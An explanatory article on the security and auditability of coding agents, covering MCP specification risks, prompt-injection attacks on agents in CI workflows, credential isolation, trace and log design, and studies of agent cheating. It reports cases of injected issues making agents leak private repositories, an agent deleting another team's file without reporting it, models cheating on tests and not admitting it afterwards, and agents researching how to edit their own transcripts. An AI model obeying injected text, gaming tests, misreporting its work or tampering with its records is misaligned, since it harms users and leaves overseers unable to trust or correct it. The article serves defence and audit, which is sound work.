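In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri give a more balanced account. They work for Akamai, which sells security products. They credit the revision with ending the hijacking of protocol sessions and stopping servers from sending users unsolicited prompts. But they warn that the specification leaves developers to choose how to protect the state that a client sends back. A developer might also trust the unsigned `_meta` object, where a client could falsely describe itself as an administrator. And if a server has clients copy sensitive arguments into the new headers, those arguments may be exposed to every proxy and log along the way.

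Kale is also concerned about MCP Apps, an optional extension that lets a server supply interactive pages inside the AI application. The host runs each page in an isolated frame, but a malicious script there could still show the user a fake request for information. A team that doesn't need these pages can avoid the risk by using a client that doesn't support them.

### Agents that run without a user

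MCP's sign-in procedure is designed for someone at a browser, which is a problem for an agent that starts at two in the morning. An engineer can sign in beforehand, and the authorization server may issue a refresh token, which the client exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. The July version documents how to request a refresh token. But the nightly agent would then act under the engineer's identity, with a credential that might last for months.

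Soria Parra and Delimarsky plan to give such agents their own identities, built on existing standards. A server could then recognise the nightly agent as a separate program acting for the team, and the agent could give a subagent fewer permissions than it has. The maintainers also want to finish support for proof of possession, which ties a token to a secret key held by the client. A thief who copied the token from a log couldn't use it without the key. An injected instruction could still cause harm because the misled agent's client has both the token and the key.

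Until these features exist, the team can create a separate account for the agent with only the permissions it needs. That also lets the team revoke the agent's access without locking out an engineer.

### Keeping secrets outside the sandbox

A harness that runs outside the sandbox can also keep the credentials out of it, so a model following an injected instruction can't find the chat token in the sandbox's files. The attacker therefore can't steal the token and use it later, and the danger mostly ends with the run.

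During the run, however, the agent can still ask the harness to use the token. The sandbox does not block this, because the agent is supposed to post messages. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that operating systems have the same problem, because an injected instruction inside a tool's result is well-formed data and breaks no rule about files or processes. The paper also objects that many policy checks run in the same process as the agent they supervise.

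Zou and colleagues propose a mandatory layer outside the agent that would label untrusted text before the model reads it, keep those labels on anything the agent saves to memory, and check actions down to the level of operating system calls. The labels could help when an agent saves an injected instruction and follows it days later. They support the design with a security analysis and a comparison with existing systems, but these don't show how it would perform against attackers. The system would also depend on somebody setting the right policies.

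Network limits are simpler, but they don't prevent leaks when a permitted service can publish data. If the nightly agent may reach only the code host, it can't send the billing code to an attacker's website, but it might be able to post it in a public issue. Malicious instructions can also spread within a team of agents. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* reports a demonstration in which this happened because the agents trusted internal messages by default. The risk is greater when subagents inherit the main agent's credentials.

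### Agents in CI

Agents in CI often read text from strangers, since anyone can open an issue in most public repositories. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, built a program that traces such text through a workflow to the agent's prompt and on to any later scripts. In 13,392 workflows, it reported 519 vulnerabilities, and they confirmed that 496 were exploitable, about one for every 27 workflows.

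Of the program's reports, 95.6% were correct, but that figure doesn't show how many vulnerabilities it missed. Wang and colleagues gave priority to reporting 187 previously unknown cases to the maintainers. Only 26 replied, and 24 of those had accepted or fixed the problem when the study appeared.

Few ready-made actions have a setting that controls who can start the agent, so maintainers shouldn't assume that theirs does. Wang and colleagues found one in only 21 of the 1,033 actions they examined, though that total includes 301 that turned out not to use a language model. Workflows can also impose their own restrictions, as most of those in Ogenrwot and colleagues' study did.

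*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven attack scenarios on real GitHub workflows, using five setups from four AI providers. The scenarios covered stolen credentials, manipulated judgement, disrupted service and malicious configuration files. Two of the configuration-file attacks also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face, so moving to another code host wouldn't necessarily help. Hiding credentials can't prevent manipulated judgement, because a reviewing agent with no secrets could still be persuaded to recommend a bad change.

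Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes how researchers used a public GitHub issue to gain editing rights over a whole Google Cloud project. They combined two faults in Google's GitHub action for its Gemini agent, which left a credentials file exposed to the agent and didn't properly enforce its list of permitted tools. If the credentials had been in a separate job, the faulty tool list would have exposed much less.

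Splitting the work into a job that reads and a job that writes would help in a case like this, but the first job can still influence the second. In an example that Wang and colleagues adapted from OpenAI's Codex repository, one job asks the agent to choose labels for a new issue, and another applies them. Whoever writes the issue can therefore influence which labels the second job applies, without having access to that job. The harm is small if the second job can only add labels, but would be much greater if it ran the agent's answer as a command.

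Jobs can also affect each other through shared storage. Wang and colleagues describe Clinejection, an attack analysed by the security company Snyk, in which prompt injection through an issue led to a corrupted cache. A separate release workflow then used that cache, which made it possible to publish an unauthorised package. Workflows that publish software should therefore not load caches that an agent's job can write to.

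GitHub Agentic Workflows separates reading from writing by design, but Levi reports in *GitLost* that Noma Security used a public issue to make an agent reveal data from an organisation's private repositories. Noma disclosed the problem in July 2026, and there were no confirmed attacks outside its demonstration. According to Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, the agent could read every repository in the organisation and post public comments. Those permissions were enough to leak the data, even without permission to change code. An organisation can prevent this particular leak by giving an agent that answers public issues access only to the public repository.

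GitHub's detection job may catch some of these leaks before the write job publishes anything. But it relies on a model, and an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a 95% chance of being caught, an attacker who made twenty attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through, and a real attacker would also learn from the failures.

The nightly agent is safer if its repository is private. It works on code and tests the team wrote, it can't reach most of the internet, and a program writes its chat message. It can publish only one draft pull request, which only people with access to the repository can see. But the agent runs outside libraries, whose files and error messages were written by strangers, so an injected instruction could still reach it and lead to a harmful change in that pull request. The engineer who reviews the request in the morning has to read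 the code itself, because the agent's explanation could come from the same instruction.

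## What record is left, and whether it can be trusted

Suppose an engineer merges the nightly agent's pull request 482 in December, and in April two customers complain that their invoices have been wrong for months. An auditor finds that the fault came from that change and wants to know how it happened. The engineer has forgotten, the sandbox no longer exists, and the explanation in the pull request came from the model. The auditor needs a record made at the time:

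| Information | For pull request 482 |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The text of the task, and the timer, person or agent that started the run |
| Versions | The exact model, system prompt, tool descriptions, harness and commit |
| Actions | Each call with its arguments, result and time, including failed calls |
| Authority | The account that made the request, and the person who gave the agent access to it |
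| Approvals | Who approved the change, when, and what they saw |
| Integrity | Evidence that nobody, including the agent, has altered the record |

Versions are easy to record badly. A model's name may be an alias, for example. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company regularly changes the model behind the name `chat-latest`, so a log with only that name doesn't identify the model that wrote the patch. Similarly, a team that logged only the ID of a prompt stored with OpenAI could lose the text, because the company announced in June 2026 that it would retire these reusable prompt objects. And since 30 October, developers have been able to replace the tools in a running Agents API session, so the list of tools logged at the start may not match the tools the model had when it opened the pull request.

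It can also be unclear who authorized an action. An agent in the Agents API can now schedule its own follow-up work if the developer turns this on, and the record of that later run should link to the task a person originally set. Approvals may come from OpenAI's reviewer model, so the record has to show whether a person or a model made each decision. Even a person's approval can be weak evidence of review. Anthropic has found that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, which suggests that many people barely read them.

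### Replaying a record and reproducing a run

A durable engine replays a run by reading back the saved results, which can help the auditor follow what the agent did in December. Reproducing a run means giving the model the same input again to see whether it does the same thing. This can only show how the model tends to behave now.

Models usually choose their words partly at random. Some have a temperature setting that reduces the randomness, but developers can't change it for GPT-6 Astra. Small differences also add up over a long run. If each of 100 steps had a 99% chance of going the same way again, the whole run would repeat only 37% of the time.

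A model can also change while its name stays the same. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images, and advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations. An auditor who repeated an image task from those three days would be testing a different system. Once a vendor retires a model, nobody outside the company can rerun it.

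Replay also depends on the record being accurate. If someone had changed the saved test error, replay would use the altered text. For pull request 482, the auditor can get better evidence by checking out the old commit, installing the same library versions and running the tests with and without the patch. These runs don't depend on the model, and they might show that the patch passed every test and that no test covered the two customers' special rounding rule.

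### One pull request in four records

Suppose the agent opened the pull request through the code host's MCP server. The July 2026 version of MCP fixes the names of three fields for W3C Trace Context, a web standard for linking records that different programs make of the same work. The main one is `traceparent`, which the client puts in the request's `_meta` object:

```
"_meta": {
  "traceparent":
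    "00-7c1e4a9d20b84f6ea3d5c90b1f2e8a47-5b0d93e1a7c4f862-01"
}
```

The first two digits give the version of the format. The next 32 characters identify the trace and stay the same throughout the run. The 16 after that identify the span that made this call. A span is the record of one timed operation. The final `01` means the sender recorded the trace. Each program that handles the request creates its own span and records which span called it.

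Software can then arrange the spans as a tree, with the nightly run at the top, the tool call below it and the server's work below that. According to Model Context Protocol, the tree can appear in any tool compatible with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting traces and logs. MCP servers may now ask the user questions only while handling a client's request, so each question also belongs to a particular call.

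These fields link the records but don't contain the prompt, the arguments or the result. Each program has to log those itself. The code host probably won't send its internal spans to the nightly team, so the team will see only its own part of the trace. It can still give the code host the trace ID and ask for the matching log entries.

OpenTelemetry also replaces MCP's own Logging feature, now deprecated, which let a server send log messages to the client. Servers that run locally over stdio can write their messages to standard error instead. With remote servers, the client may no longer receive the messages, because the server's operator chooses where to send OpenTelemetry data.

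MCP exchanges are logged only if somebody builds the logging, although Adimulam and colleagues write that they "are logged and synchronized with orchestration state". Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, more accurately call MCP necessary but not "a complete governance solution", and note that companies using it still rely heavily on their own auditing and approval procedures.

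An SDK trace has more of what the auditor wants because it includes the model calls. The auditor can see the test error that the agent read just before it edited the billing code. The saved items of a hosted session serve the same purpose. Since 2 October, the Agents API has let developers retrieve the messages and tool calls from a single turn of the main agent without listing the whole session.

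CI best records the beginning and end of the work. The repository preserves the workflow file as it was that night, and the pull request shows the changed lines, the reviewers and the person who merged them. Git, the repository's version control system, computes each commit's ID from its contents and history, so altering a commit changes its ID. However, the agent could have set the author's name in a commit to anything, so the account that the code host recorded when it received the change is better evidence.

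A durable engine's event history precisely records the step's name (`open_pull_request`), the patch, the pull request number (482), and the step's start and finish times. If the team ran the whole agent as one activity, though, the history contains little else.

| Question about pull request 482 | MCP trace | SDK trace or hosted session | CI record | Event history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was the task? | Missing | Present | In the workflow file | Present if the team passed it as input |
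| Which model and prompt? | Missing | Usually present, but the name may be an alias | The agent's name, but often not the exact model | Present if they were arguments |
| What did the call contain? | Only what the programs chose to log | Arguments and result | The changed lines and the job's output | Arguments and result |
| Whose access did it use? | Missing, unless the server logged the user | Usually missing | The account that opened it | Usually missing |
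| Who approved it? | Missing | Approvals during the run | Reviews and the merge | Approvals sent to the workflow |
| Who could alter the record? | Whoever runs the tracing system | The team, or the vendor | Administrators of the repository | Whoever runs the engine's database |

No single column covers every question, so the auditor has to combine them. This is much easier if the nightly program puts the same run ID in the trace, the workflow's input and the pull request. Otherwise the auditor has to match entries by time, which becomes unreliable when several agents work at once.

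### Work that leaves no entry

If the agent runs `bash fix.sh` and that script opens a pull request, the trace contains only the command and whatever the script printed. If the agent wrote the script with an editing tool, its text is in an earlier entry, but a script that came with an outside library may have been deleted with the sandbox. The same problem affects programs that call tools, unless the harness logs each call. A proxy that logs every outgoing request would record the pull request however the agent opened it, but not the agent's reason for opening it.

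Subagents can also leave gaps in the record. If the harness doesn't pass the trace ID to a subagent, the subagent's calls appear as an unrelated trace, and the main agent's record has only the short summary the subagent returned. OpenAI's new history for single turns covers only the main agent, so it leaves out a subagent's searches.

The gap is wider when another organisation runs the second agent. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets one agent delegate work to another without seeing its plans, tools or prompts. This protects each company's secrets, but Xiong and colleagues point out that it makes debugging and assigning liability harder. They conclude that real use will need fuller audit trails than A2A guarantees.

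Compaction causes a less obvious gap. The log may hold the customer comment about special rounding even though a summary had replaced it in the model's context before the agent changed the code. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that the agent had the rule in its context and failed to follow it. To prevent this, the team has to record what the model received with each call. Saving each message once and listing the messages included in each call takes far less space than saving every prompt in full, which would repeat most of the conversation.

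Even this doesn't always work, because the team can't read the encrypted item in Codex's compacted history. Since 30 October, the Agents API has compacted conversations in the background by default. The agent may keep working while the API prepares the new summary, so the record should show when that summary took effect.

Many tracing systems also keep only a sample of traces to save money. If the team keeps one run in ten, there is a 90% chance that it has no trace of the December run. Sampling suits a website with millions of similar requests, but a team whose agent runs once a night should keep every trace.

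### Who keeps the record, and for how long

GitHub deletes workflow logs and artifacts after 90 days by default, so by April the auditor would find the pull request but not the output of the job that opened it. Temporal deletes the history of a finished workflow after a period the team sets. Teams often choose these periods to save storage, without considering how long a billing error might go unnoticed.

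If the agent runs on OpenAI's Agents API, OpenAI holds the main record. It retains the session's state so that the agent can continue later. The United States is the only region where the API supports data residency, which fixes where OpenAI stores a customer's content. The API doesn't support Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request. Running the sandbox on the team's own machines doesn't change this, because OpenAI still holds the session.

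OpenAI set these terms when it launched the API in September 2026. Its changelog lists no change to them up to 5 November, and in late November OpenAI still listed the Agents API as ineligible for Zero Data Retention. OpenAI keeps session state until the customer deletes it, so the December session could still exist in April, though anyone with permission to delete sessions could have removed it. OpenAI also keeps logs for detecting abuse, normally for up to 30 days, but these exist to enforce its own policies and don't give the team an audit trail. The team should copy the session's items to its own storage at the end of each run.

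A team that can't accept these terms could run the loop itself with the Agents SDK and call the model through the Responses API, which is eligible for Zero Data Retention. The team would then have the only copy of the conversation, so any trace it failed to save would be lost. OpenAI notes that data sent to a remote MCP server is still subject to that server's own retention policy, so the code host and the chat company may each keep part of the record for different lengths of time.

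One reason vendors want to keep records is safety monitoring. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some dangers appear only across several interactions, such as when an agent carries on after a user has told it to stop. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing looks for these dangers by having software check related conversations while the content stays in storage the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of an alert but can't read the conversation. Anthropic instead requires customers to let it keep logs for safety monitoring, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). An auditor can compare a vendor's copy with the customer's account, but the copy also adds another place from which private code could leak.

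Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding whether people qualify for credit. A coding agent that repairs billing software would normally not count as high-risk, but an agent that ranked job applicants would, and its logs would need longer retention than GitHub's default.

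The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company should check which date now applies to its system. The words "under their control" also matter for hosted agents, because a company whose only log is held by a vendor may have trouble showing a regulator what happened.

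### Why the agent's own report is not enough

An agent that cheats can still write a convincing summary. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

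Gray Swan has tested 20 models. The results below include figures that InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
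| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

An agent that ran every night would cheat about three times a year at the lowest rate and on most nights at the highest. The nightly agent's real rate could differ, since its task may offer fewer shortcuts than Gray Swan's scenarios. The rates for the three Google models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so an auditor can infer very little from which company made the model, which is another reason to log the exact version.

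In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute studied whether agents admit to cheating, which these figures don't show. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating tried it at least some of the time. When researchers asked about it afterwards, the models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have sincerely misunderstood the rules, but the morning message would still mislead a team reading it.

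The models' written reasoning was also a poor guide to their actions. Many cheated without mentioning it, and Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the actions in question, because it controls how much it writes. In other cases, a model's reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action anyway. The list of commands and results is therefore better evidence for an auditor than the agent's explanation of them.

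Someone still has to read that list. AISI used a language model to review the transcripts and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. It then used cases people had found to estimate how many the model missed. AISI treats its counts as a minimum. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also searched transcripts with a software tool. People checked every case of successful cheating that NIST reported, but NIST warns that the tool may have missed others.

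Checking only the flagged runs can't solve that problem. Suppose 40 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and the tool flags 30 of them along with 20 honest ones. People who read the 50 flagged runs will clear the honest ones, but they will never see the ten cheating runs that the tool missed. To look for those, they also have to read some of the 950 runs that weren't flagged, and a random sample of 100 would still include none of the ten about one time in three.

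A team can instead set up the task so that software detects cheating with certainty. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) argues that human inspection and model judges can be unreliable, and builds shortcuts into coding tasks. An agent that uses one leaves clear evidence. The nightly team could put a file of expected test results in the sandbox, tell the agent not to open it, and log every attempt. This would catch only the kinds of cheating the team had thought of.

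An agent can also pass tests by cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else do so. The nightly program rejects patches that change a test, but a patch could still recognise the invoice used in the test and return the expected total for that invoice alone. Some tests should therefore stay where the agent can't read them.

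### Keeping the agent and the record apart

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents involved in a hacking incident had researched ways to edit or delete their own transcripts. A team should therefore store its records where the agent can't reach them. If the nightly agent's trace is a file in the sandbox, the agent can change it with an ordinary shell command. The harness should send each entry to outside storage as it happens, using a credential that can add entries but can't change or delete them.

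The team can also make later changes detectable by giving each entry a checksum that depends on all the entries before it:

*h*(*n*) = H(*h*(*n* − 1), entry *n*)

Here H is a checksum function for which nobody can practically find two inputs with the same result. If someone alters entry 40, its checksum and every later one change. A person who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the team should keep a copy of the last checksum somewhere else, such as in the fixed chat message that the program posts each morning. The method can't detect an action that nobody logged, or an entry that was false from the start.

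Other agents may also need to be kept from reading the record. Vaid found that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, and that most copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected. The effect carried over to a different problem with no examples to copy, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

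This complicates the earlier suggestion that the nightly agent should search closed pull requests before proposing a fix. If an engineer closed one because the patch was a cheat, the agent might learn the trick from it. The team could have a program give the agent only the maintainers' comments, such as the one about the special rounding rule, and leave the rejected code for the auditor.
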